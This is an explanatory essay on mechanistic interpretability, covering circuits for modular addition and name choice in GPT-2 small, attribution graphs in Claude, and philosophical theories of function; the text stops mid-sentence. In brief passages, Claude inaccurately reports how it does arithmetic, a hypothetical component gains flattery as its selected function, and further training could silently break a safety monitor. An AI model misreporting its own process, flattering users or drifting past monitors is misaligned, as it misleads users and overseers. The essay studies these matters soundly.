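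The interventions are more convincing. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network's average penalty (its loss) rose sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Finally, they blocked the ten patterns of activity that carry the cosines and sines to the output, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

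This is about as good as evidence for a mechanism gets, since for most purposes the explanation can be used in place of the network. But it explains only one kind of network doing one task, and Nanda and colleagues say that finding the explanation took a lot of manual effort. The network's behaviour alone would not have revealed its method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums, so a researcher has to examine a particular network to know how it adds.

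### Choosing between two names

Language models do much messier things than modular addition. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the circuit behind one narrow skill in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this type. A simple way to do the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left.

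The circuit consists of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. A head "attends" to a position when it draws information from there. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues found the important ones by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced what one head sent along one route with what it would have sent for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" dropped, that route had been carrying information the preference depended on.

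They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Also signal the repetition, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
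| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

Separate experiments support several of these descriptions. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

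To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the activity of every head outside it with an average. They measured performance as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which averaged 3.56 in the full model. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, so it kept 87% of the performance. They use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's.

Faithfulness was a weak test. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the more complete circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The simpler circuit did badly even when the heads were chosen at random. The full circuit passed with random removals, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal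 made its score differ from the model's by up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score. The full circuit is therefore clearly missing some of what the model does on this task.

The backup heads also show how an intervention can mislead. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, performance fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. That experiment alone might suggest that the name movers hardly matter, when they normally do most of the copying. If removing a part has a large effect, the part is probably involved, but a small effect doesn't show that it does nothing.

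Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to predict a new failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should lead it to make more errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model favored the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so in 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Even so, a mechanism is worth having because it supports this kind of prediction about what happens when the inputs change.

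### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues found the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the one for the capital of Texas, using a method that *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes in detail. Besides attention heads, a transformer has layers of neurons that process the information at each position. The researchers train a readable stand-in, called a cross-layer transcoder, that replaces these layers with features, only a few of which are active at any one time.

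For a given prompt, they run the real model and copy its attention patterns into the stand-in. They also add "error nodes" to make up whatever difference remains between the two. With the attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product. In the notation of *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which uses the same approach, the influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is:

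*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is how active the first feature is, and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the effective strength of the connection. An attribution graph shows all these influences as arrows. The researchers prune it to the parts that matter most, group related features by hand and test the result by intervening in the real model.

In the graph for 36 + 59, the pathway that estimates the sum starts with features for adding something near 57. These lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. In the last-digit pathway, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two pathways together give the right answer. The last-digit step relies on what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup table, much like the table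 of single-digit sums that children memorise.

When asked, Claude described the schoolbook method, which is correct but isn't the one in the graph. The researchers also traced its answer in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as before.

Some of these features also work outside arithmetic. The one for adding a 6 to a 9 became active when the model had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 to a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The researchers had named the feature based on sums, and it behaved as named in a bibliography too, which is good evidence that the label describes what the feature does.

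The method can also contradict researchers' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. Instead, after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began. In 25 other poems, the researchers switched on a feature for a word they chose at that point, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. However, they found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan ahead, or the method may not always detect planning.

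The method gave no satisfying insight on three-quarters of prompts, and even the successful graphs leave a lot out. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the real model, a graph can't show why a head attends where it does. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in French, an important step seemed to run through attention, and the graph left it out. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, explained the attention heads but not the neuron layers, although GPT-2 small couldn't do the task when they removed every neuron layer after the first.

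The way Lindsey and colleagues intervene on the model guarantees that some of the internal effects a graph predicts will appear. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin".

### Larger models, narrower explanations

Much of the circuit research of 2026 aims to reduce the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that automatically traces a circuit through a language model's own neurons, groups its parts and describes each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features. Other work applies the method in new ways. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses it on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* compares a model's written reasoning with the circuits behind it.

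Automation should let researchers produce many more graphs, but each one still covers very little. A graph in *DifFRACT* explains the activity of one feature at one position and one step of noise removal, not a whole image. Each graph used to check written reasoning describes one prompt. By contrast, the explanation of modular addition covers every input the network can receive, and the one for GPT-2 small covers sentences built from 15 templates. So as researchers have moved to larger models, their explanations have become narrower.

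Researchers can partly make up for this by looking for the same features in other prompts, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the journal. But a single attribution graph is more like a record of what the alarm did on one occasion than like the pump's line of code, which describes what the alarm does at every rate a nurse could set.

Small models also remain useful as test cases because researchers can compare new findings with old ones. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused GPT-2 small and the sentences about two names partly to allow this comparison.

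### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. For example, exclusive or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One circuit could compute it by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combining the answers. Another could check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first". Both circuits produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

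Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 ways. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interventions had the effects each algorithm predicts. They found matches for both algorithms, with 159 different ways of matching them to the network. The median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

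Some of this is less alarming given how the experiment was done. The 85 circuits were tested on whether they worked alone, which is close to the faithfulness test that Wang and colleagues had already found too weak. A completeness test would probably reject many of them. XOR also has only four inputs, and a richer task gives researchers more chances to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a network on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations for each gate fell, at least up to four gates.

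The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test based on interventions. The problem also arises outside logic gates. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that anyone who expects this should show why it would.

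They also discuss whether it matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions, and this causes no problems. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. That seems reasonable as long as the competing explanations agree about the cases people care about. The pump shows how this can fail. Three rationales fitted its alarm equally well until the drug's concentration changed, and then they implied different thresholds. Two mechanisms that agree on every test so far could likewise predict different behavior on a new kind of input, which is where a safety engineer would want to rely on them.

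### When any algorithm fits

A more radical objection concerns what it means for a network to run an algorithm. Causal abstraction, a widely used answer, requires interventions on the network to have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

Suppose a network is shown two pairs of shapes and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm is to check whether each pair matches, then compare the results. A researcher who thinks that certain activity in the network represents whether the first pair matches can run the network on an input where both pairs match, but replace that activity with the activity from a run where the first pair didn't match. If the network uses this algorithm and the researcher is right about the activity, the answer should change from "yes" to "no".

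The information about the first pair is usually spread across many units, so researchers apply a mathematical map that rearranges the network's activity to bring that information together. They generally allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under certain conditions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that activity in each layer can lead to any of the possible outputs, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

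The theorem applies only to networks that can do the task, but their experiments went further. They searched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, for an algorithm that solves the problem of the two names. With a flexible enough map, they found a perfect match. This is probably because such a map can do much of the computation itself, so a match reveals little about the model.

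Restricting the maps to simple ones seems to fix this. In the same experiments, the match found with simple maps improved roughly as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled reason for the restriction, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some information in ways simple maps would miss. Researchers who use only simple maps may therefore overlook real mechanisms, but if they allow more flexible maps they risk finding mechanisms that aren't there.

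Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They agree that a network may well implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that most of those facts explain nothing. They hold that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untried inputs, and that only some matches between an algorithm and the network allow this. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports their view. A flexible map no longer matched the algorithm to the network when it was tested on sentences with names it had not been fitted to.

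This is a good reply, and it gives researchers a practical test, which is to check an explanation on inputs of a different kind from those they used to find it. New examples of the same kind aren't enough, because the flexible maps often passed that check. By this standard, the added sentences about "Mary" and the volume of *Polymer* are a better test than another hundred sentences or sums like the original ones.

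The objection also applies to some circuits more than others. Nanda and colleagues read the frequencies from the network's own weights and activity, and the heads in GPT-2 small are parts of its architecture, so neither explanation depends on a flexible map. The objection applies more to attribution graphs because they rely on a trained substitute with millions of features, which makes the interventions in the real model more important.

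### A chip with a known design

Researchers can rarely check an explanation of a network against the truth, because nobody knows the truth in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understood completely. They simulated an early microprocessor running three video games, then removed single transistors to see what stopped working, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some removals stopped only one of the three games.

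These transistors carry out basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. They aren't specific to *Donkey Kong*, which happened to depend on an operation that the other games could do without. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods had found real structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, has a similar moral. Its fictional neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that all those with display problems have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't understand how a computer works.

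Circuit researchers can do more than remove parts. They can also read every weight, insert activity from another input and replace a component with a formula. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers have nearly unlimited access to artificial networks, which neuroscientists can only imagine having to brains. But researchers still have to supply a hypothesis about the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' hypothesis about how a network does modular addition was precise enough to predict the network's output scores. Even a fully correct list of the neurons needed for the task would have been much less informative.

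Most circuits in language models fall somewhere between such a list and the full explanation of modular addition. The interventions show that certain features affect the output, and the graph gives a plausible order of steps. But people often name the features by looking at examples of text that activate them, and the *Donkey Kong* mistake is easiest to make at this step.

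## Function: what a component does and what it is for

Researchers usually name part of a network for what it does, using verbs such as "detects", "copies" and "suppresses", and sometimes they add "in order to". In doing so, they often attribute a function to the part, not just an effect. A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping is its function. Philosophers disagree about why, and which claims about a circuit's function are true depends on which of their theories one accepts.

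### Contribution or history

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, now known as its causal-role function. An analyst picks a capacity, such as the body's ability to deliver oxygen to its tissues, and works out what each part adds. The part's origin makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) points out that this account applies equally well to the pistons of a car and can also assign functions to parts that contribute to disease or death.

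Most function claims in circuit research are of this kind. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) measures function this way for questions that need an intermediate answer. In the Dallas example, the intermediate answer would be Texas and the final one Austin. The researchers alter the prompt, restore one component to its original activity, and measure how much of the original result returns for each answer. They assign the component a role by comparing the two results, and treat effects below 1% as negligible.

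Such a number shows that a component matters, but several accounts of what it contributes may fit the same number. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The sudden silencing also upsets downstream circuits, so the disrupted song doesn't show what the region itself contributes. A better experiment would test a particular account's predictions about which later activity should change and which should stay the same.

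Causal-role functions also provide no standard for malfunction, and Cummins didn't want them to. On this view, a heart that can't circulate enough blood lacks that function. Likewise, a "harmful request" feature that stays inactive during a harmful request hasn't failed at anything.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. For example, windscreen wipers are on cars because they clear water. Christopher Boorse objected with the case of a leaking gas hose. If the fumes overcome everyone who tries to mend it, the leak remains because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function.

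Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a history of selection. A part's selected function is the past effect that led selection to keep parts of that type. The philosopher Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. If striped zebras left more offspring for that reason, deterring flies is what stripes are for, even on a zebra whose stripes fail to do it. Because the function depends on history, a part can have it without being able to perform it. A selected function could justify saying that a part does something "in order to" produce an effect.

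Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed an account of artefact functions that centres on designers' intentions. It starts with a use plan, a series of actions by which someone can reach a goal with the artefact. Roughly, people can ascribe a capacity to an artefact as its function if the designers selected it for that capacity and communicated the plan to users, and if there are good grounds to believe that the capacity helps the plan succeed. The infusion pump's alarm meets these conditions even before it has warned anyone. An attention head in GPT-2 doesn't meet them, because no designer selected it for a capacity.

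### Marr's levels and Tinbergen's questions

Two schemes from the study of brains and animals help to classify these theories. David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that we need to explain an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what steps it follows, and which physical parts carry out those steps. Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, set out four questions about behaviour in 1963. For birdsong, the questions are what triggers and controls the singing, how it develops as the bird grows up, how it helps the bird survive or breed, and how it evolved.

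| Question | Marr | Tinbergen |
|---|---|---|
| What does it compute, and why does that suit its surroundings? | Computational level | Survival value, in part |
| By what steps? | Algorithmic level | Causation |
| In which physical parts? | Implementational level | Causation |
| How did it develop in this individual? | – | Development |
| How did it arise over generations? | – | Evolution |

Marr's levels leave out history, while two of Tinbergen's questions are about it. Training a network blurs the distinction between those two questions, since it is both how the individual network developed and the only process that could have kept a particular circuit because of its effects.

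*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies Marr's levels to AI by asking who needs which explanation. Suppose a bank uses a trained system to score loan applicants. The teller needs to know *what* the system does, or which inputs produce which scores. Applicants and regulators mostly ask *why*. Engineers who want to change the system need to know *how* it works and sometimes *where* in the hardware this happens.

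Zednik answers the "why" question by identifying the pattern in the world that the network's outputs follow. His example is a famous, probably apocryphal network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. The photographs all showed friendly tanks in sunny weather and enemy tanks under clouds, so the network learned to give the right answers by classifying the weather.

This is the right question for a regulator who wants to know whether the loan system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk, but answering it doesn't show what a particular component is for. For example, "it follows the weather" would be true of the tank network whichever of its components produced that behavior.

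### Whether training selects

The case for giving components selected functions goes like this:

1. A part has a selected function if a process of selection or learning kept it because of an effect it had.
2. In training, a network's outputs produce feedback, and the training procedure uses that feedback to change the weights.
3. The procedure tends to preserve combinations of weights that lower the penalty and to alter those that raise it.
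4. Some components are therefore in the finished network because of effects that lowered the penalty.
5. Those components have the selected function of producing those effects.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends an argument of this kind. If a pattern of activity in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, regularly accompanied pictures of pandas, training would preserve the weights through which that pattern leads to the label "panda". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models. Neither argument requires the network to want anything. Butlin thinks AlexNet has functions but no goals, because goals require a kind of learning that takes account of how a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

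The most serious objection is that natural selection acts on competing variants, while an ordinary training run has only one network. Zebras with stripes, for example, did better than zebras without them.

Garson's version of the theory drops the usual requirement that things reproduce, so a brain cell can gain a function by outlasting other cells because of something it does. But hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, and resisting erosion isn't what their hardness is for. To exclude rocks, Garson requires that the things belong to a population, meaning a group of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects by using shared resources.

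The attention heads in one network might just about qualify as a population under selection. Once one head has removed most of an error, little remains to drive changes in the others, so the heads share something like a limited resource. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests instead that the random starting weights supply the variation and training amplifies the useful patterns. Both ideas are a stretch, because training alters heads but never eliminates one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads both before and after training.

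A mathematical result makes the lack of rivals look less important. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a method of training a network through random mutations of its weights is equivalent, for very small mutations, to gradient descent with some random noise added. If mutation and selection can give a component a function, it would be odd to say that a nearly identical component produced by gradient descent has none.

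It wouldn't be inconsistent, however, because selected functions depend on history and the two histories differ. With mutation, the computer tries different weights, whereas with gradient descent it calculates which way to move them. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as selection anyway, on the grounds that including biased forms of search does little harm. The bias arguably even helps the argument, since gradient descent picks each change because it should lower the penalty, while mutations in zebras arise whether or not they are useful.

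Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and selection*, argues that calling learning a selection process cannot justify assigning functions to beliefs. A network's components may have functions even if training is not a selection process. Butlin draws on Nicholas Shea, who treats learning from feedback as a separate source of functions from natural selection. Millikan also allows for derived functions, which a part gets from the mechanism that made it, if that mechanism's own function is to make such parts. Here the mechanism would be the training procedure, which people designed to lower the penalty. Every component might then have a function even if it never had rivals, but perhaps only the vague one of helping to lower the penalty.

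A second objection is that gradient descent changes all the weights together, so no single weight can take the credit. For one small step this isn't a problem. The penalty on that batch changes by approximately

Δ*L* ≈ −η · [(∂*L*/∂*w*₁)² + (∂*L*/∂*w*₂)² + …]

and each weight has its own term. If the learning rate η is 0.01 and the slopes for two weights are 3 and −1, the penalty falls by about 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.1, of which the first weight accounts for 0.09.

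Credit is much harder to assign to a whole component over a whole training run. One head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights, and whether changing one of them helps depends on the state of the rest of the network at that point in training. The same difficulty arises in biology, because natural selection acts on whole animals, yet biologists still assign functions to hearts. So the objection mostly counts against very precise claims about which effects led training to preserve a component.

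### Parts that nothing removed

Step 4 of the argument is only that *some* components are present because of their effects. If a weight makes no difference to the penalty, its slope is zero and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a typical decay setting of 0.1, an idle weight loses one part in 100,000 per step, so after 100,000 steps it still has about 37% of its starting value.

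A part may also persist because it comes with something useful. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point in 1979 with the cathedral of San Marco in Venice. A dome that rests on round arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, which they called spandrels. The mosaics in these spaces fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the architect wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of making the same mistake with animals. When one story about a trait's usefulness failed, biologists tended to look for another and rarely considered that the trait might be a by-product.

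Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that biologists are right to look for reasons. He compared them to engineers who take apart a competitor's product and ask why one wire is so thick. They assume there is an answer, and usually there is. Dennett also disputed the example of the spandrels, because builders knew other ways to fill those corners and so had some choice.

For networks, Dennett's advice seems good for finding hypotheses but poor for confirming them, because it is easy to think of a use for almost any component. To accept that use as the reason the component exists, researchers need evidence that could have shown the component to be a by-product.

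### The head that lowers the right answer

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing between two names includes "negative name mover heads", which lower the score of the correct name. Their causal role in that task is to make the model slightly worse at it.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary text. The number means head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. When GPT-2 small reads "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentences about two names, other heads predict "Mary", which is already in the text, and head 10.7 lowers the score for "Mary" in the same way, though not by enough to change the answer.

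Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. That figure needs some caution, because it was 45% under a measure based on the size of the changes in the penalty, and similar tests preserved over half the effect of many other heads. Still, copy suppression is clearly a large part of what this head does, and it explains a result that had looked puzzling.

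The head also shows how much a component's causal-role function depends on the chosen capacity. It hinders one narrow task but improves text prediction overall, though only on average, since it makes almost as many predictions worse as better.

McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that none of this explains why the head exists, and they offer three theories. One is that the head formed to limit overconfidence. Suppose a model raises the probability of its most likely token from 0.98 to 0.99, which lowers that of the only alternative from 0.02 to 0.01. If the most likely token is correct, the penalty falls by about 0.01, but if the alternative is correct, it rises by 0.69. Head 10.7 does reduce the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it.

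Another theory is that head 10.7 formed to correct early heads that copy words too readily. Those heads learn to copy because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. The third theory is that head 10.7 offsets a tendency to repeat the current token, which GPT-2 may have because it uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them. But weaker copy suppression also occurs in the Pythia models, which have separate tables, so the shared table can't be the full explanation.

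McDougall and colleagues suggest tests that use saved copies of a model from different points in training. They also warn that the reason a head forms may differ from the main way it helps the finished model. Similarly, feathers may have spread because they helped in mating displays or kept animals warm, and only later helped them fly. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" in 1982 for a trait that comes to serve a new use. Head 10.7 also lowers the scores of related tokens, such as "prison" after "prisons", and may have started doing so after it had formed for some other reason.

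One of the head's effects looks very much like a spandrel. If researchers remove the name mover heads, nothing predicts "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and the score for "Mary" partly recovers. This drop in suppression accounts for 39% of the compensation in that experiment. The recovery doesn't show that the negative heads exist to protect the model from damage. That explanation isn't absurd for GPT-2, because its training included dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. But the Pythia models trained without dropout, so nothing damaged them during training, and protection against damage can't be why training kept their copy suppression.

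Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024), cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, later found in experiments that compensation for removed heads is only partial and varies from one input to another. We would expect roughly this from a by-product, though a poor backup system might look the same.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites an early example, a neuron in an image classifier that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Does this mixture serve a purpose?

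Nelson Elhage and colleagues argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a network can save space by storing more features than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks to do this, and the networks succeeded when each feature was rarely active. In one case, five features shared two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each neighbour and as −0.81 on the other two. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every value and sets negative results to zero, only the right feature remains, at about 0.69. The method breaks down when several features are active together, which is why it works best for rare ones.

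If this is why a neuron is polysemantic, the sharing itself has a plausible selected function. It lets the network use more features, which lowers the penalty.

In 2023, Victor Lecomte and colleagues described a different way for several features to end up sharing a neuron, even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises their work, the random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a pressure towards sparse activity can then preserve the sharing. The team established this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. In these cases the neuron's response to each feature may still have a function, but the sharing arose by accident and training did not remove it.

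Simple arithmetic suggests how common such accidents might be. If each of *n* features starts out closest to a random one of *m* neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*). For 100 features, that is about five pairs with 1,000 neurons and about 0.5 with 10,000. Accidental sharing therefore also becomes rarer in wider networks, so finding fewer polysemantic neurons in a wider network wouldn't show that the sharing was there to save space.

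Later work has mostly made researchers more careful about which evidence counts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says that a neuron's mixed responses don't by themselves show what causes them. To show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, researchers have to recover that many features from its activity, and labeling its neurons isn't enough. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that in language models, the inputs that activate a neuron for several concepts may share a word, so a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may just be responding to "bank".

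### Selected functions and intended functions

Even if the argument from selection succeeds for some component, its function comes from the penalty and the training data, so it may not be one that anybody wanted. In the tank story, the developers wanted a network that recognised tanks. But a cloud detector would be working perfectly when it caused the network to label a friendly tank as an enemy on a grey day, because training kept it for distinguishing clouds from sunshine.

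Training on human ratings brings selected and intended functions closer together, because people's judgements become part of the feedback. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo, 2023) argues that models trained this way can have the kind of history that gives their internal states meaning. But training depends on the ratings people actually gave, so if raters preferred flattering answers, a component's selected function could be flattery even though the developer was trying to prevent it.

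A component can also get its intended function before it has any effect, as the pump's alarm did, or long after training. Suppose engineers find a feature for harmful requests and build a monitor that alerts staff whenever the feature is active. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, the feature now has an intended function, because the engineers have selected it for its capacity to signal such requests and given it a place in a use plan. If training kept the feature for any effect, it was the effect on the model's answers. Further training could therefore change what activates the feature in a way that improves the answers but makes the monitor fail.

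## Explaining circuits by the training objective and the data

If training can give a component a function, then we should look at the training to explain why the component exists. A training explanation accounts for a circuit in terms of the objective, data, architecture and learning procedure that the developer chose.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that we currently understand networks best through their training objective and data. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, are enough to write a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can work out how it distinguishes a cat from a dog by reading them all. The code is also more useful to someone who wants to change the system, because the finished weights are of little use beyond the task the network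 already does.

Their reasoning depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out rules that matter. Recognising objects depends on many arbitrary facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network learns such facts from its data, and no short description of the network could contain them all.

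This argument also limits Lillicrap and Kording's own proposal. The data are part of the recipe, and they accept that nobody can communicate the data straightforwardly. A general recipe also doesn't single out a circuit, because "gradient descent made it better at predicting text" is equally true of every useful attention head in GPT-2. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), a primer that recommends this approach, concedes that the link from the ingredients to the finished network is "typically not rigorous". An explanation of a particular circuit has to identify what in the objective or the data favoured it over the alternatives.

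### Watching a network develop

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, criticised researchers in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) for examining only finished networks. A component may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that was never useful. Someone who sees only the finished network can easily mistake either for an important part and invent a plausible explanation for it.

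In one of Saphra's examples, a model represents "football" and "match" as closer together than "uncle" and "football" in "My uncle drove me to a football match". The model might be grouping words by grammar, or it might only have learned that "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra thinks the training history helps distinguish these explanations. Early in training, language models mostly capture relations between nearby words, and they learn longer-range relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. That is what we would expect if the model builds up a hierarchy.

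Saphra argues in her essay that causal claims need interventions, not just history, and that some simple claims need no history, since people knew that hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes a stronger claim for history, that someone who doesn't understand a model's origins doesn't "understand why anything works". The essay's position is more convincing, because a part's causal-role function, unlike its selected function, doesn't depend on its history.

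### Why modular addition leads to circles

The most complete explanation of a circuit by its training so far is for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer adds numbers by placing them around circles at several frequencies. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training would produce this method when others also work. A network could instead memorise every sum by using two neurons for each pair of numbers, which together output 1 for the right answer to that pair and cancel out for every other pair. For addition modulo *p* = 113, this method takes 25,538 neurons, uses no circles and is always right.

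Morwani and colleagues studied a simpler network than the transformer. It has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input. A neuron has three lists of *p* weights, *u* for the first number, *v* for the second and *w* for the candidate answers. Given the numbers *a* and *b*, the score for candidate *c* is a sum over all the neurons:

score(*c*) = Σ (*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))² · *w*(*c*)

The margin for one sum is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. The network's margin is the smallest margin across all *p*² sums.

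Training favours large margins because, even after a network gets every training example right, widening the gap between the scores raises the probability of the right answer and so lowers the penalty. A network could widen the gap indefinitely by growing its weights, so developers usually add a second penalty on the size of the weights. Colin Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that as this second penalty shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest total penalty approaches the largest margin possible for weights of a given size. Morwani and colleagues measure that size by cubing the size of each neuron's weights and adding up the results. This suits their network because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight.

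Their theorem covers networks with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, which is 448 for *p* = 113. With the total size of the weights fixed at 1, the largest possible margin is

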